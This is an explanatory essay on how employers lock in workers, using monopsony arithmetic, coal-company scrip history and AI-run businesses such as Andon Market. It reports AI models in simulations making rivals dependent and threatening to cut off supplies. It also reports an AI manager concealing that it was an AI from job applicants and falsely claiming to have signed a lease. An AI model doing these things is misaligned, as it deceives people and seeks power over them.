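# How an AI Employer Could Trap Its Workers, and How Labor Law Broke Such Traps Before

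## What ties a worker to an employer

In labor economics, *lock-in* is a state in which a worker would lose so much by leaving a job that the employer can pay less or demand more and still keep them. Employers have deliberately created it many times, in mining camps, on plantations and in mill towns, and legislatures, courts and unions took generations to undo it. The subject is relevant again because AI systems have begun to recruit, direct and pay people. Whether such a system could hold workers the way a coal company once did depends on a few economic ideas, most of which require only arithmetic.

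Most of the history comes from four older arrangements. Under the *truck system*, an employer paid wages in goods, store credit or *scrip* (tokens or notes that kept their face value only in the employer's store), so workers who left could take little of that pay with them. In *debt bondage*, a worker labored as security for a debt, on terms that kept the debt from being paid off. In United States law, *peonage* means compelling someone to work off a debt. Barriers to changing employer made the move unlawful or expensive. They survive in the *stay-or-pay clause*, under which a worker owes the employer money for leaving before a set date, and the *tied visa*, a residence permit that depends on staying with one named employer. In a *company town*, the employer owned the housing and usually the store, so workers who lost their jobs also lost their homes.

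### The lowest wage a worker will stay for

A worker's *outside option* is the best alternative they would have on leaving, such as another job, public support or self-employment. The *cost of leaving* is whatever they pay or forfeit once, because of the move: weeks without income, a moving van, a repayment to the old employer, a bonus that had not yet fallen due. Someone who weighs the two purely in money will stay as long as

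current wage ≥ outside wage − (cost of leaving ÷ expected hours in the job)

Suppose another employer offers $20 an hour, leaving costs $2,000, and the worker expects to spend 1,000 hours in whichever job they choose, about six months of full-time work. The worker would earn $18,000 by moving ($20,000 less the $2,000) and the same by staying at $18 an hour. The present employer can therefore pay $18 and keep a worker who calculates correctly. Leaving can easily cost $2,000, since a worker paid $20 an hour loses that much in two and a half weeks without work.

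The number of hours worked matters as much as the size of the cost. Spread over 2,000 hours, a $2,000 cost of changing jobs lets the employer cut pay by only $1 an hour, but over 250 hours the worker would accept a cut of $8, to $12 an hour. A one-off cost most affects people who expect to work for a short time, including seasonal and temporary migrant workers. The rule also assumes that the worker can raise $2,000. Someone with no savings may have to stay at $17 or $16 an hour even though changing jobs would pay for itself within months, so the formula probably understates the employer's hold on poor workers.

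An applicant who had other offers and knew about a $2,000 penalty would probably want better pay before signing, so the employer would gain little from the penalty. Lock-in therefore seems most profitable where the worker did not foresee the cost or had no other offer, or where the employer could add the cost after the work began.

### Monopsony

Some workers can leave a job more easily than others, so a pay cut usually drives away only some of them. Economists call a labor market a *monopsony* when an employer can cut pay without losing most of its workers, because they have few other places to go. The word literally refers to a market with a single employer, which Caldwell and Naidu (2020) point out is rare, and the modern theory also covers markets with many firms.

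The usual measure is the elasticity of labor supply to the firm, written here as *e*. It is the percentage of its workforce that an employer loses when it alone cuts pay by 1 percent. If *e* is 2, an employer that cuts pay by 10 percent loses about 20 percent of its staff. In the textbook competitive market, *e* is infinite, so an employer that cut pay by even a cent would lose all its workers.

A wage formula follows in two steps. Let each worker add value *V* per hour, and let the employer pay everyone the same wage *w*. Raising pay by 1 percent costs 1 percent of *w* for every worker already there. It also brings in *e* percent more workers, each of whom yields a profit of *V* − *w*. The employer gains by raising pay until the two amounts match, which happens when *e*(*V* − *w*) = *w*. Rearranged:

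wage = value of the worker's marginal output × *e* / (1 + *e*)

"Marginal output" is what the last worker hired adds. The worker gets 80 percent of that value when *e* = 4, about 67 percent when *e* = 2, and half when *e* = 1. Writers sometimes state the gap between that value and the wage as a share of the wage, which makes it 1/*e*, as *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* explains. At *e* = 4, the worker loses 20 percent of the value, which is the same amount of money as 25 percent of the wage.

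Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, gathered 73 studies and found a median *e* of 1.9 and a mean of 3.0, with the middle half of the estimates between 1.2 and 3.7. The estimates vary with the method used. Studies that follow a change in wages, either randomized or caused by an outside event, average about 2. Studies that follow a firm after a jump in demand for its product average about 4, perhaps because a firm with new orders also recruits harder or improves conditions, which brings in workers that the wage alone would not. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), a synthesis of earlier meta-analyses, also shows that results depend heavily on such choices. The direct estimates it covers have a median of 1.4, which would leave workers 58 percent of what they add, but it also gives a milder estimate that puts pay about 12 percent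 below what they add. The evidence that employers have this power is stronger than the evidence on how large it is.

Two experiments on online platforms come closest to the kind of work an AI now hands out. In one, described by Caldwell and colleagues, researchers offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small computer tasks, extra image-tagging at a randomly chosen rate between 5 and 15 cents an image. Higher rates drew only slightly more takers, which put *e* near 0.1. In the formula, that would mean pay of 9 percent of the value of the work. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because these workers had already finished a screening task and were deciding whether to do one more batch, not where to earn a living. The other experiment raised Uber drivers' earnings per trip by 10 to 50 percent for a week. Drivers who could also drive for Lyft, its rival, responded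 significantly more strongly to the pay on offer, so a usable outside option weakened Uber's hold on them even though any driver can quit by closing the app.

A cost of leaving affects *e* directly. Suppose a hundred workers have the same $20 outside offer and 1,000-hour horizon as before, and their costs of leaving are spread evenly from zero to $4,000. A wage cut from $20 to $18 costs each of them $2,000 over those hours, so the fifty whose costs of leaving are below $2,000 quit. If the employer adds a $2,000 exit fee for everyone, nobody quits over the same cut, even though the number of rival employers and the wage they offer have not changed.

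### A trap or a good job

A low *e* does not show that anyone is trapped. People also stay through a pay cut because they like the work, the hours or their colleagues, and Caldwell and colleagues think such differences between jobs are probably the main source of employers' power over pay. A worker at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager, told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had". If he turned down a dollar more elsewhere for that reason, his employer would have some monopsony power over him without having done anything wrong.

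The wage alone doesn't show whether a worker is trapped either. Someone earning $18 an hour might turn down a $20 offer because the job is pleasant or because leaving would incur a $2,000 fee. The test is whether the worker would stay on the same terms if leaving cost nothing and everything else were unchanged. A worker who likes the job would stay, but one held by the fee would leave unless the employer paid another $2 an hour.

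Some cases are hard to settle with this test because one feature of a job can be both a benefit and a penalty. Cheap company housing attracts workers, but it also makes quitting harder if the family must move out within a week of the last shift. It helps to separate what the job provides while someone does it, which anyone would expect to give up on quitting, from what the worker loses on top of that, such as wages already earned, the right to remain in a country, or time to find another home. These losses count even if the employer didn't create them. A worker whose town has no other jobs is also locked in, though the remedy for that may lie outside the contract.

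### The AI employer

An *AI employer* is an AI system that recruits, directs and pays people, even if someone else is their *legal employer*. The legal employer is the person or organization that the law holds responsible for a worker's pay and conditions. Economists would call the AI employer the principal, the party that sets the work and pays for it.

Sometimes a worker hired by an AI has a clear legal employer. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, hired the staff, but Andon Labs, which built the experiment, formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. In other arrangements, no legal employer is evident. On RentAHuman, a marketplace that *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) dates to February 2026, AI agents post tasks, pick workers and pay them. An agent has no legal identity,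 so someone else must be party to the contract, and a worker with a complaint about withheld pay needs to know who. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) names three candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that holds the account, and the platform.

An AI employer needs people mostly because it has no body. A shop needs someone to paint the walls and deter thieves, and general-purpose robots are not quite ready for that, according to Andon Labs in remarks reported by blooloop. JURIST also lists errands such as checking that a shop address exists, which requires someone who can go there. Other tasks require a legally recognized person. An AI agent without legal identity cannot sign a binding lease, and some websites will not let it open an account. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the voice of a shop's AI manager, lists both the lack of a body and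 the barred accounts among its limitations. Better robots would reduce the need for physical help, but the agent would still need a person to sign the lease.

An employer that depends on people can keep them by paying more or by making it costly to leave (lock-in), and paying more is often more expensive. A raise goes to everybody, including those who would have stayed without it. For a hundred workers over 1,000 hours each, the difference between $20 and $18 an hour comes to $200,000, while a clause that makes leaving cost $2,000 takes a few minutes to draft. Lock-in can also strengthen the threat of dismissal. In a model by Caldwell and colleagues, a worker makes an effort only if the wage exceeds the outside option by at least *c*/*P*, where *c* is what the effort costs the worker and *P* is the chance that the employer catches and fires someone who slacks. If *c* is $1 an hour and the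 chance is one in four, the premium is $4 an hour. If dismissed workers also have to pay the cost of leaving, that cost can replace part of the premium.

Better pay can also be more profitable than lock-in. The same review cites research by Emanuel and Harrington on a large warehouse employer, where a higher starting wage reduced departures and raised productivity. Workers who stay only because they cannot afford to leave may do the minimum, and their low effort could cost a small shop more than a raise would. A competent profit-seeker would choose lock-in where effort is easy to check and the worker has nowhere better to go, as in a good deal of low-paid work.

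An AI employer could tie workers to their jobs without wanting to dominate them or having any concept of a trap. Luna told Sherwood News that its success "is measured by the store's profitability and brand growth". A system with a target like that and the freedom to vary contract terms could try paying one group of workers weekly while holding back part of another group's pay until the end of the season. If the second group quits less at the same wage, holding back pay improves the figures, and the system keeps doing it. A human manager could run the same trial, but it would take longer and someone in the office would be more likely to object.

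Tests in simulated businesses give some evidence that current models find such strategies without prompting. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, ran a simulated vending business and planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". According to test notes titled *Andon Labs*, an early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, went further. Told that only the most profitable agents would survive the year, it made a rival dependent on its supplies and then threatened to cut them off to dictate prices.

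The targets were competitors, not employees, and Fable 5 remarked in its reasoning that the customers were only part of a simulation, so it is a guess that an AI employer would treat real workers the same way. The guess is fairly modest, since the old company stores also made people dependent and then set the terms. Models also differ a good deal. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks before the Fable results, reported none of the deceptive or power-seeking conduct of earlier Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, and it made less money.

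## AI systems that already hire and manage people

Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of two real businesses, the shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The agents often managed carelessly, but they treated their human staff far more gently than the models in Andon Labs' simulations treated competitors.

### Hiring at Andon Market

In the spring of 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI named Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and a $100,000 budget to open a shop and hire staff, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna chose the stock, haggled with suppliers, and ordered the internet service, trash collection and security system. *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, an April 2026 NBC News article reposted unofficially by NBC News Clone, reports that Andon Labs staff opened Luna's bank and email accounts, approved its larger purchases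 and told it to make hiring an early priority. A person also signed the three-year lease, although Luna told the reporters it had signed it.

Luna wrote the advertisement for a "Store Operations Associate", set the pay and posted the job on Indeed. It counted more than 100 applicants. It immediately rejected many of them, including students looking for part-time work, citing a lack of retail experience. It interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off, and hired two of them before the shop opened. By the summer there was a third hire, according to Pirate Wires.

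Luna told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. When someone at Andon Labs asked why, Luna replied that mentioning it in the listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". The harm was probably limited, since an employee who objected to an AI boss could quit, and none of the published accounts mentions a penalty for quitting. Hiding a $2,000 repayment clause for the same reason would do much more harm.

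A sign painter whom Luna found through Yelp also didn't know at first who the client was. The painter told NBC News that the experience "felt a bit like a scam", but finished the mural anyway: "I am just a worker trying to do a job." The painter asked for anonymity for fear that Luna might retaliate, though nothing suggests that it would have.

Luna's first job offer didn't include health insurance, and its only benefit was a discount on the shop's merchandise. The lack of insurance made the job worse but also easier to leave, since many Americans stay in a job partly to keep their insurance. An employer trying to tie workers down would have included it. The pay seems to have been good. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a newsletter post apparently written by an AI agent, summarizes Andon Labs' findings from both businesses and reports that the AI managers paid above the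 market rate and raised pay when asked. The post is second-hand and argues a case, so its details may not be fully reliable.

Luna could watch employees at work through still images from a security camera. When one image showed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour, Luna tightened the phone rules in the staff handbook. "We saw that, and thought, wow, it feels dystopian," said Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs. A human manager with a camera could have done the same, but Luna changed a rule for everyone because of one image, after they had accepted the job on other terms.

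### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, to its knowledge the first time an AI boss had done so. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. On one of those late shifts no one else was on duty, and the shop opened 68 minutes late, according to TechFeed, which summarizes a report by The Decoder. TechFeed also lists personal snacks bought on the company card, ignored instructions and unauthorized absences from the shop floor.

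Luna had written a lateness policy six days before it hired the worker. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal. The worker was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift. If the first three late arrivals were unexcused and fell within 30 days, a warning was due by then.

But Luna had lost track of its own handbook. It recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. LobsterBlog counts 27 late arrivals among staff at the two businesses and reports that the AI managers forgave every one without a warning. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports instead that Luna gave progressive warnings. The eleven unrecorded arrivals fit LobsterBlog's account better.

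Andon Labs then asked Luna to run "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit". According to LobsterBlog, Luna still recommended a formal warning at first, and chose dismissal only after a manager at Andon Labs made it clear that this was the desired outcome. People at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

It is debatable how far this counts as an AI firing someone. Andon Labs says its human managers intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision, as Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* relays from TIME. Forgiving lateness is neither illegal nor unethical. Luna's verdict was reasonable under its own policy, but humans raised the question, hinted at the answer by asking whether the worker was "the right fit", and did the firing. The company concedes part of this, calling it "a single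 event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act".

The episode showed the other employees that they had little to fear from Luna without a human backing it. On its own, Luna kept the chance of dismissal (*P* in the earlier model of effort) close to zero, so no affordable pay premium would have made workers punctual. An exit cost would not have improved discipline either, because workers had little reason to fear being dismissed and incurring it, though it could still have held down wages.

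Petersson thinks a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". That seems likely, and it means Luna's forgetfulness protected this worker for weeks. But forgetfulness would be a poor safeguard for workers in general. An AI manager has to keep track of every shift to enforce a lateness rule, but with a single instruction it could have ordinary payroll software hold back part of everyone's wages until the end of the season.

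### How other models handled the same case

Andon Labs replayed the case with other models to see whether Luna's verdict was unusual. The Star reports that the most advanced models would also have fired the worker, while weaker ones hesitated more. This is useful evidence that stronger models will dismiss people when the record supports it, but weaker evidence of how they would manage a shop, because judging a finished record of lateness is easier than noticing the pattern over several weeks, which Luna failed to do.

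The company also gave models scenarios in which the interests of staff and business conflicted. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, sided with the employee 63 percent of the time, according to LobsterBlog, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 percent of the time. If each scenario forced a choice between the two, GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the employee 26 percent of the time. An operator could then more than halve how often its AI manager sides with workers by switching from GLM 5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, without changing their contracts.

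Luna's model has changed at least once, so the employees have worked for more than one manager under the same name. The shop opened with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its manager. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model behind the dismissal, though Stan still gives Sonnet 4.6. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows that by December the tablet on the counter read "Claude Fable 5.2". Fable 5.2 succeeds the model that schemed against a competitor in simulation. It may behave differently from that predecessor, but the gentle treatment that staff received in the spring came from another model.

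Petersson expects AI bosses to generally become harsher. "The models are increasingly being trained to be more ruthless and follow goals," he told reporters, adding that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The replay results are consistent with his worry but don't establish it. Firing someone who is late for three out of four shifts is not ruthless, and a better model might just be better at applying a fair rule.

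### The café in Stockholm

An agent named Mona runs the Stockholm café. When the café needed a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help, according to Fortune (2026). Other agents under Mona handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. Petersson told the magazine that the café had passed a labor inspection, which is some reassurance about working conditions, although it comes from the head of the company being inspected.

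Mona's faults as a manager seem to come from inattention. It bought four first-aid kits and sent staff messages outside working hours. The newsletter betteconnects describes such messages as much more of a taboo in Sweden than in the United States. Luna also booked an internet installation for 8 a.m. on a Sunday and only then asked an Andon Labs employee whether she could be there. A manager that runs around the clock, every day, can easily intrude on people's free time without any wish to control them.

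The two agents were just as careless in granting what employees asked for. LobsterBlog reports that they approved every request for time off, including seven that came with less than 48 hours' notice and left the business closed. When one employee asked to work every day in May to save for a car, Luna agreed, which the newsletter says broke California labor law. Luna later wrote that it "was optimizing for feeling like a good employer rather than being one."

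This last case matters more for lock-in than the closed doors do. The employee wanted the extra shifts and Luna tended to accommodate requests, so neither had a reason to object. The law limits working time partly because people who need money will offer to give up their rest. A manager that grants every request removes that protection as surely as a harsh one would. An AI employer could therefore leave its workers worse off than the law allows, even if it did only what they agreed to.

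### A shop that is losing money

Andon Labs told both agents to make a profit, and both have had difficulty doing so. By mid-August Andon Market had $61,186 left of its $100,000, according to LobsterBlog. (The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that the shop is "down $62k", probably because it mistook the remaining balance for the loss.) Four months' rent at $7,500 a month would account for $30,000 of the $38,814 spent. Luna also made some smaller mistakes, including misprinted mugs and $700 worth of prints of its own art.

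The tablet that KQED photographed for its report of December 2, 2026 also shows an unlabeled figure of $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop lost about $35,000 in three and a half months, or $10,000 a month. That is close to the earlier pace, so this reading is plausible. At that rate the money would run out in less than three months.

Luna therefore had a motive to spend less on its staff. It had a profit target and a shrinking balance, and wages are one of the few large costs that a shop with a fixed lease can cut. Yet through the summer it was generous with pay and time off. This is evidence against the idea that any AI with a profit target will soon look for ways to trap its workers, but it is weak evidence, because Luna may have missed the opportunity just as it missed the lateness.

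### Hiring for a single task

An AI agent and a worker on the RentAHuman marketplace have a much shorter relationship than they would in a shop. Once the worker has finished an errand and been paid, there is no job left to quit. The main risk for the worker is not being paid.

Unpaid money can also keep a worker from leaving, even over a very short period. Suppose an agent owes someone $10 for a finished errand and releases it only after a second errand, which takes an hour. If the worker has no other way to recover the $10, they would do the second errand for up to $10 less than they could earn elsewhere in that hour. This is the earlier formula with a small cost and a very short horizon, so even a brief delay in payment matters when people work by the task.

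### Why the staff stay

Luna's workers disagree about what it is like to work for it. Felix Johnson, one of the first two hires, said in April that having an AI watching was "not that bad, at least not yet". The part-time worker who spoke to Pirate Wires found the job easy. Ynetnews reported that other workers described being managed by an AI as "nauseating and disgusting".

The part-time worker would probably stay even if he would lose nothing by leaving, so by the test set out earlier he is not trapped. People who find the work nauseating and still turn up are harder to classify. Most likely they need the wage and have no better offer, which gives their employer some power over them. Luna did not create that situation, and nothing in these accounts suggests it tried to make it worse. It did not lend the staff money, house them, hold back their pay or charge them for leaving.

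Andon Labs deserves some of the credit. As the legal employer, it guarantees the wages, and it reviews what Luna does, so Luna could not easily have withheld pay even if it had found an advantage in doing so. The company also runs the shop to show the public what AI can do, and reporters visit regularly. An owner interested only in profit might give an agent the same target and more freedom over contracts. No one has yet published a trial of that kind with real employees.

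## Wages that could be spent only at the company store

Luna's staff earn dollars, which they can save or spend in any shop. From the late nineteenth century until the 1950s, many American coal miners drew much of their pay in scrip. Historians have mostly argued about whether the company stores that accepted it overcharged. But high prices alone don't tie anyone to a job, because they work like a pay cut, which a miner could escape by leaving. Even a store with fair prices could help trap miners if they never had enough cash to leave, or if the company stopped their credit when they tried.

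Company stores were most common where mines were remote. In 1922, nearly four in five West Virginia miners rented their homes from the company and used its store, while only one in ten Illinois miners did, according to The West Virginia Encyclopedia's *Company Stores*.

### Drawing scrip

The Immigration Commission, a federal inquiry that reported in 1911, described how scrip worked in the Virginia coalfields. On the first of the month, each miner received a "stoppage card" printed with the days of the month. When he wanted to spend wages before payday, he took the card to the payroll clerk, who gave him scrip in notes of $1 to $10 and wrote the amount beside the date. He then showed the card and the scrip at the store, where a clerk punched the price of his purchases out of the margin of the notes. Other companies used metal tokens worth from a cent to a dollar, according to Martin's *Coal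 company scrip paid to miners often left them deep in debt*.

The store accepted scrip at face value, but the company would not buy it back for cash, according to The West Virginia Encyclopedia's entry on scrip. On payday the company subtracted from a miner's wages all the scrip he had drawn. It also deducted rent, electricity, fuel and doctor's fees, according to Coleman's *Coal Miners and Their Communities in Southern Appalachia, 1925-1941* (2001). The miner got whatever was left in cash. Sometimes nothing was left, and his pay envelope came with a curling line across it that miners called "the snake".

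Most scrip was an advance on wages the miner had already earned. The Immigration Commission found that companies seldom issued a miner more scrip than they owed him. They could owe him a lot because payday came late. M. F. Moran, a critic of company stores, wrote in a letter that appears in the West Virginia Commissioner of Labor's *Formation of District 17 of the United Mine Workers of America* (1890) that miners in most of the state received their January wages in late February. By then the company would owe a miner earning $60 a month almost $120, less any scrip he had drawn. If he drew $40 in scrip, he was in effect borrowing money the company already owed him.

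A miner who needed cash sooner could sell his scrip at a discount. Traders in West Virginia bought it at least 25 percent below face value, and independent stores near the mines often accepted it at 10 to 30 percent off. Drawing on interviews with miners' wives, Greene (1990) found in *Strategies for Survival* that small businesses near the camps paid 60 cents on the dollar, while some banks reportedly paid 90.

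### What scrip cost a miner

Suppose a miner earns $60 a month and draws $40 of it in scrip. If the company store charges 10 percent more than other shops, the scrip buys goods that would cost $36.36 elsewhere. He loses about $3.64, or 6 percent of his pay. If he instead sells the scrip for cash at a 25 percent discount, he gets $30 and loses $10, or almost 17 percent of his pay.

Miners accepted the larger loss because they needed cash for things the store didn't sell. Moran knew many who sold scrip at that discount to pay their union dues. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, warns against treating the discount as a measure of the store's prices, because much of it was the price of having cash before payday. The miner in the example pays $10 to get $30 perhaps a few weeks early, which amounts to interest of a third.

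The discounts put a rough upper limit on store prices. In 1908, the saloons and storekeepers that bought scrip for 65 to 85 percent of its face value used it to buy provisions from the company store. A buyer who paid 85 cents for a dollar of scrip must have expected goods worth at least 85 cents elsewhere, so that company store probably charged at most 18 percent more than other stores. Where scrip sold for 65 cents, the company store could have charged up to 54 percent more. Most companies banned such sales, perhaps because they let outsiders profit from the companies' stores.

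### Why employers used it

Martin summarizes two of the explanations for truck in George Hilton's *The Truck System* (1960), the classic history of the practice in Britain. Official coins and notes were scarce, so an employer might not have had enough to pay everyone. An employer could also profit as a retailer by selling shoddy goods at inflated prices.

Both reasons fit the early Appalachian coal camps, which were a long train ride from any sizable town. Someone had to bring in flour and boots, and scrip saved the company from hauling in cash that thieves might steal. But companies kept their stores long after transport had improved. Scrip still let them hold on to their cash for longer, and it guaranteed that customers would pay, since the company deducted their purchases from their wages.

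A store also gave an employer a way to cut pay quietly. A miner knew his rate per ton, but to notice a rise in store prices he had to remember what dozens of goods had cost the month before. Fishback points out that in a downturn a company could therefore raise prices before it lowered wages. Recent immigrants were probably the easiest to mislead. About 10 percent of West Virginia's miners spoke no English in 1908, though that share fell to 2.9 percent by 1920.

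Tan (2006), in *Regulating Wages in Kind*, uses British evidence to explain the higher prices in company stores more favorably, as interest on the employer's credit. The employer took almost no risk because it could recover the loan from wages. Workers who borrowed elsewhere usually paid at least as much. Tan concludes that the truck system benefited both employers and workers and cut wages by less than people believe.

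Workers often needed credit because their employers paid them late, so this defense of the store's prices works only for those who would have needed credit anyway. *General Description of the Truck System* presents evidence of this from an official inquiry into Scottish mines and ironworks around 1870. Workers there waited two weeks or a month for their pay. To get some of it sooner, they usually had to spend most of the advance in the company's store or pay a fee of 2.5 to 5 percent. A 5 percent fee for getting money a week early is equivalent to interest of 260 percent a year. The general manager of one ironworks told the inquiry that its store would collapse without the advances.

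The Scottish inquiry found that company stores survived even where workers were paid every two weeks, although Moran thought that cash at that interval would free West Virginia's miners. Many families could not wait two weeks for their wages. Ralph Moore, a government inspector of mines, proposed letting workers collect at least two-thirds of their wages every Monday and Friday.

### Did the stores overcharge?

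Fishback argues that competition for workers limited what company stores could charge. A mine with an expensive store had to offer higher wages or lose men to its neighbors. During one boom, the nonunion operator Jairus Collins attracted miners by cutting store prices "to the bone". A colliery manager in Scotland told the inquiry that the company's store made it hard to hire good men.

The best price data come from a 1922 federal survey, summarized in Boyd's *The Company Town*. In southern West Virginia, company stores charged about 9 percent more in the New River district and about 5 percent more in the Kanawha district than shops in Charleston, the nearest city. Freight accounted for about half of the gap in flour prices between Charleston and one New River town, and for 22 percent of the gap in oat prices. In other districts, company stores charged the same as shops in the nearest city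 or less. Compared with independent stores in the same area, company stores charged 4.2 percent more in southern West Virginia and 7 percent more in Alabama. At 4.2 percent, the miner who spends $40 in scrip loses $1.61, less than 3 percent of his pay.

Fishback also examined the accounts of the Stonega Coke and Coal Company, which employed about 1,400 men in 1915. Its stores made a net profit of 10 to 15 percent of sales from 1910 to 1915, and about 6 percent from 1916 to 1929. Selling everything at cost would have cut a miner's grocery bill by about those percentages. A poor family would have noticed the saving, but it was far less than the miners' side alleged.

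Moran claimed that the stores robbed many workers of 25 to 40 percent of their wages. Flour that cost $5.50 to $6.50 a barrel in independent shops sold for $7.50 to $8.65 in company stores, and bacon cost 12.5 cents a pound instead of 8. At those prices, a miner lost roughly a quarter of what he spent on flour and 36 percent of what he spent on bacon. Moran's estimate therefore seems to depend on miners buying everything at the company store and on every price being as inflated as those two. Even if Moran chose the worst examples, these price gaps are many times larger than those of 1922.

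Both sets of prices could be accurate. Moran wrote in 1890, and Boyd says the requirement to buy from the company store had mostly disappeared by the 1920s. The Immigration Commission, which reported in between, dismissed most complaints about stores in the Virginia fields but found that some small companies in isolated places charged "extortionate prices". Much of its report repeats what employers said, so its finding against these companies is more convincing than its dismissal of the other complaints.

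Fishback's conclusion is limited to nonunion coalfields in the early twentieth century where miners could reach other stores or other mines. For isolated mines, Fishback says only that higher wages may have made up for higher prices. And when demand for labor fell and mines were laying men off, a miner couldn't respond to high store prices by taking a job at another mine.

Greene objects that families living near a town still could not freely choose where to shop. One train a day ran between Beckley and a camp about eight miles away, and the trip took more than two hours. A miner's wife had to be home with supper and hot bathwater when her husband finished work, so the mother of one woman in the study went to the nearest town only once or twice a year. Families in Hemphill could walk a mile to the county seat, but shopping there was difficult if they had only scrip.

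However, families' choice of where to shop varied a lot from place to place. Coleman describes company towns in the New River Gorge that were as little as a mile apart, each with its own store, and families that ordered from Sears or took a morning train to Charleston and returned that evening. The 1922 survey is better evidence of whether stores overcharged than Greene's evidence, which shows how they could have done so.

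That survey may understate the problem for another reason. Moore told the Scottish inquiry that company stores tended to set the prices for the shops around them. If the same was true in West Virginia, a company store could still have been expensive when its prices were only 4.2 percent higher than its neighbors'. The comparison with Charleston partly avoids this difficulty, and it showed a gap about twice as large in New River.

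### Low pay across a whole district

Boyd compared mining districts and reached a gloomier conclusion than Fishback. Food cost up to 15 percent less in districts with few company towns, such as Illinois and Ohio, than in districts with many. Adjusted for those prices, incomes in a district like Illinois were about 70 percent higher. Boyd suggests that miners moved freely between mines within a district but not between districts.

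Store prices explain only a small part of this gap. If food was the full 15 percent cheaper in Illinois, incomes there must have been about 45 percent higher even before adjusting for prices. Illinois miners also had a strong union, but the comparison still seriously challenges the idea that competition protected miners in southern West Virginia. Companies that competed only with their neighbors could have held down each other's store prices while pay across the district stayed low.

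### How many miners were in debt

Fishback also disputes the idea that miners were permanently in debt. Companies seldom let a miner's debt run for more than two weeks, and most miners drew no more than 60 percent of their pay in scrip. The historian Crandall Shifflett, whose work Coleman cites, found that debts to one Virginia company's stores averaged only 2 percent of sales between 1910 and 1947. If that means annual sales, customers owed about a week's purchases. The company was probably Stonega, whose store records cover the same years, so this finding may not be independent support for Fishback.

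Such an average can hide a minority in serious trouble. New workers often owed the company for their train fare, tools, first month's rent and first week's food before they had mined any coal, and Martin says that some never paid off the debt. Greene reports that many families owed the store a great deal and often had no credit limit.

The historian David Corbin, relying heavily on miners' testimony, described the camps of southern West Virginia as extremely exploitative. A conference paper, *Accounting for Coal Miners in West Virginia*, uses one coal company's books to test Corbin's view against Fishback's, and supports Corbin's. Its abstract gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. One company's books can show that such treatment happened, but not that it was usual. The same caution applies to Stonega, although federal investigators ranked two of its communities 67th and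 210th among 349 company towns, which suggests it was fairly ordinary.

Fishback has the stronger evidence on typical prices and debts in the 1910s and 1920s. The miners' complaints are more credible for earlier decades, isolated mines, and newcomers who arrived in debt.

### Savings, quitting and strikes

Scrip could make it hard to leave even if the store charged fair prices. The miner on $60 a month who draws $40 in scrip might also pay $8 for a four-room house, at the usual Virginia rate of $2 a room, and $1 for the company doctor. That leaves $11 in cash, and he must still buy blasting powder and lamp oil with it. To stop using scrip, his family would need about $40 in cash for a month's shopping. Saving that much would take almost four months, even if they spent none of the $11.

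A family that failed to save enough had to draw scrip again. According to the Immigration Commission, a miner with nothing left on payday might have to use the company store because nobody else would give him credit. Miners could draw less scrip and collect more cash, and some did. But investigators in 1925 concluded that long use of scrip encouraged poor budgeting and discouraged saving. Their judgment may partly reflect condescension toward poor families. Drawing scrip reduced the cash a miner collected on payday, which alone would have made saving difficult.

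Concetta Quattrone, an Italian immigrant in McDowell County, earned cash outside the mine by taking in miners as boarders. Her earnings helped her and her husband save enough to open a grocery store, but by then he had worked underground for ten or twelve years.

Lack of cash hurt workers most in an emergency. In May 1870 William Dodds, a Scottish miner, lost two sons within about two weeks. His fellow workers asked the company to advance him money for each burial from their own wages. The second collection came to a little over £1, but the pay clerk gave Dodds only 6 shillings in cash and the rest as an order for goods at the company store. Dodds had two weeks' wages waiting in the office, but he paid for the burial with money he had set aside for his usual grocer.

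Employers could also punish workers by cutting off their store credit. Fred Mooney was among the most productive miners at his West Virginia mine but was always in debt. As Martin recounts from Mooney's memoir, Mooney looked for a better job in other towns while the mine was idle. The store's bookkeeper heard about it and refused his wife, Lillian, any more scrip. She told the bookkeeper she hoped the union would come. By the time Mooney got home, the company had fired him and given the family three days to leave town.

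In Scotland some companies went further and punished men who took an advance and spent it outside the company store. Storekeepers kept lists of these "slopers" and stopped their future advances. At the Carnbroe works, the storekeeper helped a mine official decide whom to dismiss when trade was slow. They chose men who did not usually take advances, so a worker could lose his job because he had saved enough to live without credit.

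An AI employer that paid people partly in credits for its own services could gain a similar hold over them, even if its prices were fair. It could stop accepting the credits from anyone who took work elsewhere. This threat would matter much more to someone who relied on the credits for food or transport than to someone who used them for entertainment.

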